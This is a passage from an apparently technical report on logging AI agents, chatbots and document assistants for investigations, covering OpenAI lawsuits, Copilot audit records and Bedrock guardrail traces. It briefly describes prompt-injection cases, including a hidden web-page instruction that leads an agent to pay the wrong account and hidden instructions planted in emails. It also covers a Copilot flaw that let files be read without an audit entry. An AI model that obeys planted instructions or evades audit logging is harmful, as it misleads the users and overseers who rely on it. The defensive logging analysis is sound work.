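Fingerprints save space only when text repeats exactly. If the application writes the current time into its system prompt, the fingerprint changes on every call and the store keeps 100 near-identical copies. In the example, this would raise the total from 210,000 tokens to 1.2 million. Storing the template once and the time separately avoids the duplication.

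Shared text is also harder to delete. If two customers paste in the same letter, both records point to one copy, and the operator can remove it only when no record points to it. Matching fingerprints can reveal that two customers sent the same text, and an outsider may be able to test whether the store holds a particular short message. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate store for each client organization and, where a match would be sensitive, mixing an extra value into the fingerprints.

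### Rebuilding the exact prompt

A store of separate pieces doesn't show what the model saw on a given call. For that, the log also needs a list for each call, with:

- the fingerprint of every message, in the order the application sent them
- the place where the application cut any message short
- the text of any summary that replaced earlier messages
- the versions of the prompt template and tool definitions, and the values that the application inserted.

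The total size of these lists grows with the square of the number of calls, as it does for whole prompts, but the lists are much smaller. If each call adds one piece of text and a fingerprint takes 32 bytes, the lists for 100 calls take about 0.16 MB.

Keeping only the last call's record works as long as the application never removes text during a run. In the example, that record contains all 210,000 tokens. When Yu and colleagues deleted all but LangGraph's newest saved state, the data fell to 0.31 MB per task and the conversation was still complete. But in 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the agent at some point replaced most of its history with a summary. Codex also made less obvious cuts to its context, and the input shrank on 31% of the calls that followed a new user message. A prompt rebuilt for one of those calls by adding up all the logged messages will be longer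 than the one the model received.

Yu and colleagues tested how well rebuilding works by passing 194 model calls through a proxy, a program between the agent and the model provider that saved an exact copy of each request. They then rebuilt the conversations from the data six frameworks had stored, and all 194 matched the proxy's copies. However, they relied on those copies to tell where each call began and ended, and three of the frameworks kept the system prompt in the program's code, outside the saved data. An investigator with only the saved data could have every message and still not know which ones the model had received when it proposed a refund.

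A superficial test can miss such gaps. The same researchers deliberately built some faulty stores, and their automatic scorer gave full marks to one with its messages out of order and another missing the tool arguments. Operators should compare rebuilt prompts with recorded requests, field by field. They can do this for closed products too. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) uses proxies to trace Claude Code and Codex.

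Storing one more fingerprint of the complete request as sent takes little space and provides a safeguard. If the rebuilt prompt produces a different fingerprint, the investigator knows the prompt is wrong, though not where. Linking the records in a hash chain would add about one more fingerprint to each record. Neither measure helps with the model's reasoning, which Claude Code and Codex encrypt in their session logs.

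### Choosing which traces to keep

Sampling reduces the volume by discarding whole traces. The simplest method decides whether to keep a trace when it starts, before the agent has done anything. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that a library should supply at that point for the decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the agent is about to issue a refund, so the choice is usually random.

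A 1% random sample has a 99% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one trace. If the same fault affects m separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99^m, which is about 10% for ten traces and reaches 50% only at 69. If an agent and a payment server each draw their own 1% sample, the chance of keeping both halves of a given trace is only 1 in 10,000, so the server should follow the agent's sampling decision.

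Software that samples traces after they end, for example to keep those with errors, has to buffer every unfinished trace. At the average speed in Zhu and colleagues' data, a 100-call run takes about 47 minutes. With 10,000 runs spread evenly over a day, about 330 would be in progress at any moment. A run that waits overnight for an approval may outlast the buffer, and the software then has to keep or discard the trace before the run ends.

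Sampling by rule keeps every trace of a chosen kind, such as those from the refund agent or those that include a payment. The first rule can take effect when the trace starts, but the second takes effect only once a payment occurs. Rules cover only the risks that somebody anticipated.

Sampling may save almost nothing when traces contain no text. In an AWS example, an application with 2,000 requests an hour records 10% of its traces for $0.24 a month. Recording all of them would cost $6.94 under the same pricing.

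### Keeping the decisions and expiring the text

With the split record described earlier, an operator can keep every action, guardrail decision and approval, and sample the bulky text or delete it after a set time. If each of the 100 calls in a run produces three 1 KB records of actions, decisions or approvals, 10,000 runs a day produce 3 GB, which costs only $1.50 to ingest.

The main objection is that harmless-looking text may matter later. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction, and an agent reads the page on Monday and saves a note from it. On Friday the agent follows the note and pays the wrong account. Monday's trace has no payment, blocked action or error, so a rule that keeps only traces with one of these would discard the one record that explains Friday's payment. The supplier may also have changed the page by Friday.

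Yu and colleagues count duplicates as overhead, along with many of the snapshots that a framework makes of its own state. They treat model outputs and tool results differently because these may be impossible to reproduce. An operator short of space should delete the duplicates first, and text from outside the company, such as that web page, last.

For most agents, deleting text after a fixed period is better than random sampling. In the example, a 1% sample of whole prompts takes 4.4 GB a day, while storing all the new text once takes 8.4 GB. For less than twice the space, the operator keeps the text of every run instead of one in a hundred. Storing thirty days of this text would cost about $5 a month in standard object storage.

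At these prices, cost is a weak reason to delete the text early, and customers' privacy is a much stronger one. The retailer could keep the text for as long as refund disputes usually take to surface, or longer if the law requires it. It could also keep each message's fingerprint after deleting the text, to check whether a copy that a customer later produces matches what the agent received.

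## Consumer chatbots and ChatGPT conversations as court evidence

A consumer chatbot mostly replies to messages, so the conversation is often the main evidence of what went wrong. Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI have tested who must keep that evidence and who may read it. In one, news publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations of users who are not parties to the case. In the other, families rely on the chats of relatives who died, and the families and OpenAI disagree about how ChatGPT responded to signs of danger.

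### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. A federal court in New York has since combined the case with others, for a total of 16 according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). The publishers wanted to read ChatGPT's past answers, but some were disappearing because OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

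In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. According to The Decoder, the order followed accusations that the company was destroying evidence. OpenAI fought the order, arguing in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the affected users had nothing to do with the dispute. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already set aside. A chat deleted in July 2025 could therefore be kept longer than one deleted that November.

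A single log field reading "deleted: yes" could not show whether the text was gone, hidden from the user, or on hold for a court. The operator needs to record when the user asked for deletion, what the request covered, whether a legal hold applied, and when each data store removed the text.

### Twenty million conversations

According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 conversations. The sample excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

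In October 2025 OpenAI changed course and proposed to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matching conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims (The Decoder, 2025), which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. The publishers wanted full access to look for systematic copying. Wang found that even conversations without any of the publishers' text bear on fair use, the legal defense that permits some unlicensed copying. Fair use depends partly on harm to the market for the original, and a chatbot's summary of the news can compete with a newspaper without quoting it, so a keyword search would miss relevant answers.

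The publishers' need for all 20 million conversations is less clear. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is relevant, a random sample of 1 million would contain about 100 relevant ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The full 20 million would reduce that error to about 4%. But OpenAI had proposed 20 million itself, which made it hard for the company to argue that the sample was too large.

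OpenAI objected to the burden, saying that removing personal details would take about 12 weeks. It also told the court that it knew of no earlier order for "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang considered the sample small compared with the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores. She and the Times pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's choice set no precedent.

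OpenAI's strongest argument was privacy. In a filing quoted in *OpenAI slams court order* (Brodkin, 2025), the company stressed that each log is a complete conversation. A log can therefore reveal far more than a single question and answer. Stein accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, and Stein answered that ChatGPT users had submitted their messages voluntarily.

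Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, partly blamed OpenAI, arguing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and delete it sooner. This is a fair point about logs that only the operator uses, but it is harder to apply to a chat history, which many users want to keep and reread.

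OpenAI has complied with the order, but the two sides still disagree about what else it had. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish the company for deleting conversation logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misdescribing its search tools. The penalties could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defense, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. In early November the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

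### Redaction before and after storage

OpenAI kept the original conversations and prepared a masked copy for the lawsuit. Redacting after storage in this way lets the operator run a better detector later or mask different details for different readers. But the unmasked text still exists, so an intruder could steal it and a court could ask for it.

Redaction before storage means the application masks personal details and writes only the result to the log. This reduces what a thief can steal, but also what an investigator can learn. If a user writes "I'm 16" and the software masks the number, the log loses the fact that matters most in a case about a minor. The application should therefore run its safety checks on the original message and save facts such as the user's age group in separate fields before it masks anything. It should also use consistent labels, such as `PERSON_1` and `PERSON_2`,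 so that a reader can tell whether the user was afraid of the same person throughout.

Detectors sometimes mask harmless words and sometimes miss real personal details. The miss rate is the share of real details that the software leaves in place, and an operator can measure it only by having people label a sample of conversations by hand. OpenAI's public account describes a process "intended to remove or mask" personal information but gives no miss rate.

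Even a low miss rate matters at this scale. Suppose that one in ten of the 20 million conversations contains five personal details, and that the detector misses 1% of those details at random. About 98,000 of those 2 million conversations, or 4.9%, would still show at least one detail. Real misses tend to cluster, because software that fails to recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time. The errors would then affect fewer conversations but expose those users more. An operator should measure the miss rate separately for each language and type of detail, since a good average can hide poor performance on, for example, Arabic names.

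Even a detector that missed nothing would leave some people identifiable. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times traced one number to a woman in Georgia by using her searches about her town and people with her surname.

Combining ordinary facts quickly reduces the number of people who could have written a chat. Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 has a certain job and 1 in 500 had twins last year. In a city of 1 million adults, about two people fit both descriptions if the facts are unrelated, and one more detail is often enough to identify which of them wrote the chat. A conversation can contain dozens of such details.

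Deleting all of them would leave little worth reading, so limiting who reads the text is better protection. The New York court also limited access. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reported that the court's rules include "attorneys' eyes only" limits, and OpenAI says its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. Those limits make the masked sample reasonably safe in a lawyer's review room, but it would not be safe to publish.

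### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI that August. They accuse the company of designing a product that encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, relies on the chats and on scores from OpenAI's moderation software, which automatically checks for content such as self-harm or violence. The family alleges that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. An image Adam uploaded on the day he died allegedly scored 0%.

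OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). It also said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company accuses the family of quoting selectively and has submitted fuller logs under seal.

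The software could have flagged 377 messages and the chatbot could have suggested help 100 times, but neither count shows how often a suggestion followed a flag. To find out, an investigator needs an identifier on each flagged message and a separate record of what the application did about it, because the application could have blocked the reply, added a helpline number, sent the chat to a member of staff or done nothing.

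The scores also need a date and a source. The family presents them as OpenAI's own real-time records, but OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so anyone with a saved chat can score it later. A later score shows how that version of the software rates the message, not what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. The threshold for action matters too, because an application that acted only on scores above 90% would have acted on 23 of the 377 messages, or 6%.

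Flagging messages individually can also miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. The family cites OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled 100% of single self-harm prompts correctly but only 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A log that keeps only flagged messages and their replies would omit the earlier turns an investigator needs to check whether the safeguards weakened.

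The rules for the model changed too. According to the family, in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's chats took place both before and after the February 2025 change. The log entry for each reply therefore needs to include the version of the behavior rules as well as the model version.

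ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves facts about a user for later conversations, had allegedly recorded that Adam was 16. The application may not include a saved fact in every prompt, so the log should list the memory entries included in each one. It should separately record the age listed on the account, which may be missing or false.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine case to 11 others and paused them all until a judge could take charge. The Raines had opposed the move. By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, which would shield OpenAI from the stricter rules on defective products. The allegations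 about Adam's chats remain unproven.

### A closed account and no call to the police

A separate set of lawsuits concerns a decision by people at OpenAI, after a warning, not to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. In June 2025 the company closed the user's account for violating its rules on violent content, but judged that the chats fell short of its standard of an "imminent and credible" risk. The user later opened a second account, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

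British Columbia is among those suing OpenAI for negligence. On 3 December, a federal judge in California refused to keep most of the ChatGPT conversations secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge allowed the parties to hide instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The rest is due to become public on 8 December.

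A log entry reading "violence: account closed" would combine several steps that the court may have to examine separately. Software or a person detected the chats, the company closed the account, and somebody decided against a referral to the police. An investigator would want to know who reviewed the case and when, which messages they read, and what standard they applied. The record also needs to show whether anything connected the second account to the first.

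OpenAI treats self-harm cases differently. It said in August 2025 that it does not refer them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. The log should therefore record why a case was not referred, because an empty referral field could mean that the rules forbade a referral, that a reviewer decided against one, or that nobody reviewed the case.

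Human review also reduces users' privacy, because staff read intimate conversations. Each time an employee opens a chat, the system should record the employee's name, the time and the reason.

### Who holds the text

OpenAI runs both ChatGPT and the model behind it. Many other companies run chatbots on models they rent from a provider, so several copies of one conversation may exist.

| Holder | What the copy can show | What it usually lacks |
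|---|---|---|
| User, on a device or in the chat history | the messages on the screen | hidden instructions, scores, staff decisions |
| Company that runs the chatbot | the account, full input, displayed reply, its own checks | the provider's internal checks |
| Monitoring service or gateway | the prompts and completions that passed through it | anything that bypassed it |
| Model provider | the text that reached the model, its own abuse flags | the user's age, and changes the company made to the reply |

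The provider may not keep its copy for long. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law required it. Some customers could arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store the text in its abuse logs. The Raines sued more than four months after their son's death. If a similar case involved a company on the 30-day terms, OpenAI would normally have deleted its copy before the lawsuit began.

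Zero retention protects users from a leak or court order at the provider, but it doesn't affect the copies that the company or its monitoring service keeps. It also makes the company solely responsible for the evidence, so the company must log the input it sent, the reply it displayed, the memory it used and any refusal or warning the provider returned. The provider's request number is also worth keeping, to match the company's records with the provider's. Because providers revise their terms, the company should also note which retention terms applied on each date.

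### Fields for a consumer chatbot

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Account | account number in place of a name; age group and how the company learned it; status; known earlier accounts |
| Conversation | conversation and message identifiers; text and images sent; reply displayed |
| Memory | entries included in this prompt; date the application saved each one |
| Versions | responding model; system prompt; behavior rules; moderation software |
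| Flag | message; category; score; threshold; time of the check |
| Action | flag it answers; help message, refusal, ended chat, closed account or none |
| Human review | reviewer; messages read; standard applied; decision; time, or an explicit "no review" |
| Referral | rule in force; decision; recipient and time |
| Deletion | time and scope of request; legal hold; removal time for each store |
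| Redaction | software version; types of detail masked; whether an original remains |

Most of these fields are small, but they can still cause harm. A row containing "self-harm, 93%" reveals something about a person's health even after the operator has deleted the conversation. The flags therefore need restricted access and a deletion date, as the text does, and the list linking account numbers to names should be stored separately.

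The hardest case is when a user asks to delete a conversation that led to a serious flag. Deleting it respects the user's wishes but may destroy the only full record of what the chatbot wrote. A workable rule would be for the operator to delete ordinary chats promptly but keep those that led to a human review or an account closure for a fixed period, if data-protection law allows it to keep them. The operator should tell users about this exception before they start typing.

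## Document assistants and Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records

A document assistant uses a company's files to answer questions. When an employee types a question into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the application searches the company's emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to data in Microsoft's office software. It adds the text it finds to the question, a step called grounding, and sends the combined prompt to the model. According to Microsoft, Copilot can access only data that the signed-in user has permission to open.

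The permissions may be wrong, however. Suppose an employee asks about next year's budget, and the answer names colleagues who are about to be laid off. Copilot may have followed its rule, because somebody had shared the staffing plan with the whole company and nobody noticed. An investigator can see from the conversation that the names leaked, but finding out why requires knowing which file they came from and what gave the employee access to it.

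The people who see an answer may also have different permissions from the person who asked. Channel Agent, a Microsoft assistant that replies in a shared Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not of everyone else in the channel. Microsoft warns that the agent could summarize a file that some members cannot open. The log for such an assistant should list who could see the answer as well as who asked.

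### Retrieved, read and cited

Suppose a search returns 20 documents, the application puts passages from six of them into the prompt, and the answer links to two. The assistant has retrieved 20 documents, read six and cited two.

Someone investigating a leak needs the list of all six documents in the prompt, because any of them could have shaped the answer. An employee who wants to check a fact needs only the two links. The 14 documents left out of the prompt can explain a bad answer, for example if the right policy ranked seventh.

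### The Copilot interaction record

Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, writes a `CopilotInteraction` record to the organization's audit log when somebody uses Copilot. Auditing is on by default for most organizations but not for those on small-business licenses (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*). The main fields below come from Microsoft's current field list and its *Copilot interaction events overview*, which gives the formal schema.

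| Subject | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| User | `UserId` | account that used Copilot |
| Host application | `AppHost` | where the person used it, such as Word, Teams or the chat window (`BizChat`) |
| Surroundings | `Contexts` | file, chat or meeting in use at the time |
| Conversation | `ThreadId` | identifier of the exchange |
| Messages | `Messages`, with `ID`, `IsPrompt` and `JailbreakDetected` | identifier of each prompt and response; whether a prompt tried to get around the model's rules |
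| Resources | `AccessedResources`, with `ID`, `Name`, `SiteUrl`, `Type`, `Action` and `Status` | each file or email; what Copilot did with it; whether that succeeded |
| Sensitivity | `SensitivityLabelId`, for each resource | the company's label, such as "Confidential" |
| Blocked access | `PolicyDetails`, for each resource | policy that blocked or restricted Copilot |
| Hidden instructions | `XPIADetected`, for each resource | whether Microsoft detected an attack in it |
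| Model | `ModelTransparencyDetails`, with `ModelProviderName`, `ModelName` and `ModelVersion` | model that Copilot used |
| Plugins | `AISystemPlugin` | extensions used; `BingWebSearch` means a web search |

XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", in which an outsider hides instructions for the model in a document or email, as in EchoLeak. The flag applies to a single resource, so it can show which email carried the instructions. A value of "false" is weaker evidence because the detector may have missed an attack.

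The documentation is less clear about what counts as an accessed resource. The field list describes `AccessedResources` as everything Copilot "accessed in response to the user's request", while the overview refers to the files that Copilot "used" to respond. Neither description makes clear whether the list includes a file that the search found but the model never received. An investigator also has to check `Contexts`, which can include files missing from `AccessedResources`. In one of Microsoft's sample records, an employee uses Copilot in Word with `AboutElephants.docx` open, and the file appears under `Contexts` while `AccessedResources` is empty.

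Some fields may be empty or missing. The same sample gives no model details, and another gives a model name without a version. The formal schema omits `Status`, `PolicyDetails` and both attack flags, so software built strictly from it could ignore them. Microsoft's earlier field list lacked `XPIADetected` and `Status`, so an old record may lack them for that reason alone.

Microsoft also documents some gaps. The record does not identify the employee's device, and the audit log does not show when Copilot in Teams refers to a meeting transcript. The transcript of a meeting about redundancies could therefore be the source of a leak without appearing among the record's resources.

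### Where the text is kept

The audit record identifies the prompt and response by number but doesn't include their text. Microsoft stores the text in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's community site. Compliance staff can search the folder with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence for lawsuits and internal investigations.

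According to Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery*, a person must belong to the eDiscovery Manager role group to create and manage eDiscovery cases, and needs a separate role to delete text. Staff can also read prompts in Activity explorer, a Purview tool. In the older version of Microsoft's AI monitoring service, even a Global Administrator, the most powerful account in a company, needed an extra role to read prompts there.

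This separation is a sensible privacy measure, because security staff can often judge the extent of a leak without reading anyone's questions. Microsoft's incident-response playbook instructs them to do so from the list of accessed resources, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. But file names can also reveal private information, as when a record shows an employee opening "Parental leave application.docx". The formal schema marks resource names and addresses as personal data.

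The protection also depends on who holds the reading roles. heise online's *Microsoft Purview* reported that Microsoft is giving insider-threat analysts access to prompts and responses even when a company has turned on anonymization. But Microsoft has blocked scripts that administrators used to read the hidden folder directly, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026). This makes independent analysis harder but also closes a way around eDiscovery.

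The main difficulty for investigators is that the audit records and the text of prompts and answers can expire at different times. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default, while each company sets its own retention period for the text. If a company deletes the text after 30 days, for about five months an investigator can see which files Copilot opened but not what the employee asked. The missing text matters little for measuring a leak, but much more when an employee acted on a wrong answer, because nobody can check what the answer was.

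Microsoft says that a chat's text can remain searchable for up to 16 days under a policy to delete it after one day, and that a legal hold prevents permanent deletion. Investigators may therefore still be able to read a chat that the employee can no longer see.

Companies can also lose text through an outdated setting. Some still used retention policies that covered Teams chats and Copilot together, and Microsoft planned to remove Copilot from those policies in late October 2026. Redmond (2026) writes in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that these companies need to create a separate policy for Copilot. The same round of changes extends retention policies to Copilot's memory of its users, which the policies did not cover in May.

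Even when the text survives, a keyword search may return a Copilot answer without the question that prompted it. Investigators can use an eDiscovery option to add the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match. This provides needed context but also exposes more of an employee's unrelated questions.

### The flaw made public in August 2025

On 4 July 2025, while testing software that used the audit log, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without listing it in the audit record. Korman found that a user could also cause this omission deliberately. For example, an employee planning to join a competitor could have used Copilot to summarize confidential files without leaving the usual evidence.

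Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Korman reported the flaw at once, and by 10 July Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft still reported on its case page that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and on 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

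Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, which would have placed it in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It said customers did not need to act because the fix would reach them automatically. That is reasonable for future records, but it does not help a company relying on old ones. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

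*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test shows that Microsoft changed the behavior Korman reported, but a single test cannot establish that the log is now complete.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. This is weak reassurance, because the flaw removed the evidence that would have revealed misuse. The file store's ordinary access events would not have replaced that evidence, because when Copilot reads a file for someone, the log normally shows a Copilot interaction and no separate file access by that person. For dates before 18 August 2025, an empty resource list should count as "unknown", not as proof that Copilot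 read nothing.

### Recording the file when the application fetches it

Any log that takes its file list from the finished answer will miss documents that the model read but did not cite, whatever caused the flaw in Copilot. Models also leave out sources for harmless reasons, such as when two files contain the same fact. The software that fetches the text should therefore write a retrieval event before it passes the text to the model. If it cannot write the event, it can withhold the text, but then the assistant will stop answering whenever the log is down.

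Many assistants search an index, a separate copy of the documents' text arranged for fast lookup, and the file store has no record of those reads. Copilot can also use a file stored on a USB stick if it is open in Word. The application therefore needs to log every route by which text enters the prompt.

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator | In Copilot's documented record |
|---|---|---|---|
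| Query | "Halden contract notice period" | shows what the application searched for, which may differ from the user's question | no |
| Index version | built 5 March, 02:00 | shows how old the searchable copy was | no |
| Document identifier and version | `contracts-summary`, version 7 | identifies the text the model could have read | identifier only |
| Passage or its fingerprint | row 12, `9c41…` | establishes the exact words | no |
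| Rank | 1 of 20 | helps explain why the application chose it | no |
| Permission check | allowed at 11:00 through the group "Purchasing" | shows why the user had access | only the user and any policy that restricted access |
| Entered the prompt | yes, model call `s3` | separates documents read from those only retrieved | no |

OpenTelemetry's search span also lacks a standard field for the document version.

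The log needs to include the time of the permission check and the reason for its result, because access changes. If the employee leaves the purchasing group on Friday, a reviewer who looks up their access on Monday will wrongly conclude that Thursday's answer broke the rules.

Storing the passage gives the best evidence, but it copies confidential text into a log whose readers may have no right to open the document. Storing a fingerprint of the passage avoids this, but the company must keep the old version of the document to compare it with. The query can be as sensitive as the document, so it belongs with the prompts in the restricted store.

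These events take little space. If each of the 20 results needs 300 bytes, one question produces 6 KB. A company with 50,000 questions a day would log 300 MB a day, which would cost about $0.15 to ingest at the cloud prices given earlier.

The legal risk of a fuller log may be a bigger drawback. The law firm Redgrave, cited in the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article on the fix, has pointed out that a list of files Copilot opened can prompt an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files, and a fuller log lists more of them. However, the field that records whether a passage entered the prompt lets the company separate the six documents that supplied passages to the prompt from the 14 that did not, and argue for a narrower search.

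### A document edited after the answer

Suppose that at 11:00 on 5 March, a buyer at a manufacturer asks an assistant how much notice the company must give to end its contract with a supplier called Halden. The assistant finds an internal summary of contracts and answers "60 days". At 15:00 the legal department corrects the summary to 90 days, and version 8 replaces version 7. The buyer gives 60 days' notice, Halden objects, and on 26 March an investigator opens the summary and reads "90 days".

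If the log records only the file's name, the model appears to have made a mistake. If the file store still has the file's version history, the investigator can see that version 7 was current at 11:00 and said 60 days. The model's answer matched that version, so the error was in the document.

Suppose instead that the legal department made the same correction at 10:00, an hour before the question. The version history shows that version 8 was current when the question was asked, so an investigator who relies on the times would again blame the model. But the assistant's index dates from 02:00 and still contains version 7. A retrieval event that records the index and document versions shows that the model repeated what it received. The company should update the index sooner after an edit, since changing the model would not help.

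Both findings depend on somebody keeping version 7. Microsoft offers a retention label that preserves the version of a linked file used in a Copilot interaction, even if someone later edits or deletes the original. In Copilot Chat, however, Microsoft says this works for files that the user referred to but not for files that Copilot found and returned, as the assistant did here. Another feature, which would preserve shared file versions for employees under a legal hold, was still in development in October 2026, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* (2025). If a company cannot count on old versions surviving, its assistant should save the passage as well as the fingerprint, in the same restricted store as the prompts.

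## Guardrail decisions in Amazon Bedrock's logs

An application can run a guardrail on the user's message before the model reads it, on a retrieved document before it enters the prompt, on the model's answer before the user sees it, and on a proposed action before a tool carries it out. Each check needs its own record. For example, an employee's question may be harmless while an email that the assistant retrieves to answer it contains hidden instructions, and a record that the question passed wouldn't help anyone find that email.

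Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies call models from several developers, has guardrails of its own. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, they cover user inputs and model responses but not the model's written reasoning. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Bedrock checks an input against all the configured policies in parallel. If the guardrail intervenes, the application receives a message the company wrote in advance. A rule like the retailer's £100 refund limit concerns an amount of money, so the retailer would check it and log the result in its own code.

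Bedrock can keep two separate records, both of which are off by default. The model-invocation log holds the input and output of each model call, and the guardrail trace holds the results of the guardrail's checks.

### The model-invocation log

These are the main fields in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*:

| Field | Content | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `requestId` | time and number of the call | no trace identifier |
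| `modelId` | model or "inference profile" that the application called | may not name the model itself |
| `identity.arn` | AWS role that made the call | identifies the software, not the customer |
| `requestMetadata` | labels that the application supplies | optional |
| `inputBodyJson`, `outputBodyJson` | full request and response | 100 KB each |
| `inputTokenCount`, `outputTokenCount` | amount of text | none |

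Bedrock fills in every field except `requestMetadata`. The retailer should put its own trace identifier there, because otherwise an investigator has to match Bedrock's entries to the refund's other records by timestamp.

When a request or response is larger than 100 KB, Bedrock saves it as a separate file in S3, AWS's object storage, and puts a reference to it in the log entry. At four bytes per token, 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens, which the example agent in the storage calculation would exceed at around its eighth call. Companies can send the log to CloudWatch, S3 or both, but only S3 accepts the large files. A company that chooses CloudWatch and doesn't specify an S3 location would lose the longest prompts, which are the hardest to reconstruct from other records.

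Bedrock divides the text by size rather than sensitivity, so this only resembles the split record that OpenTelemetry recommends. A two-line message containing a card number stays in the log entry, where anyone with access to the log can read it.

The logging switch also applies to a whole AWS account in one region, and a company that chooses to log text will log it for every model that handles text. If the retailer turns on logging to investigate refunds, it will also record the questions staff ask a personnel assistant in the same account. Using separate accounts for the two applications would prevent this. However, the log misses calls made through some other Bedrock addresses, such as `bedrock-mantle`, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no call took place.

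### The guardrail trace

An application has to ask for the guardrail trace when it calls the model. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes the setting, a request header with the value `ENABLED`, which makes Bedrock report what the guardrail blocked and why. The trace has separate assessments for the input and the output, and can include the reason for the action and the model's own output, according to AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*. An assessment can also identify the guardrail and its version (AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* marks this as optional). The results then depend on the type of policy:

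| Policy | Field | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | category | insults, hate, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack |
| Content filter | confidence | none, low, medium, high |
| Content filter | filter strength | the company's setting |
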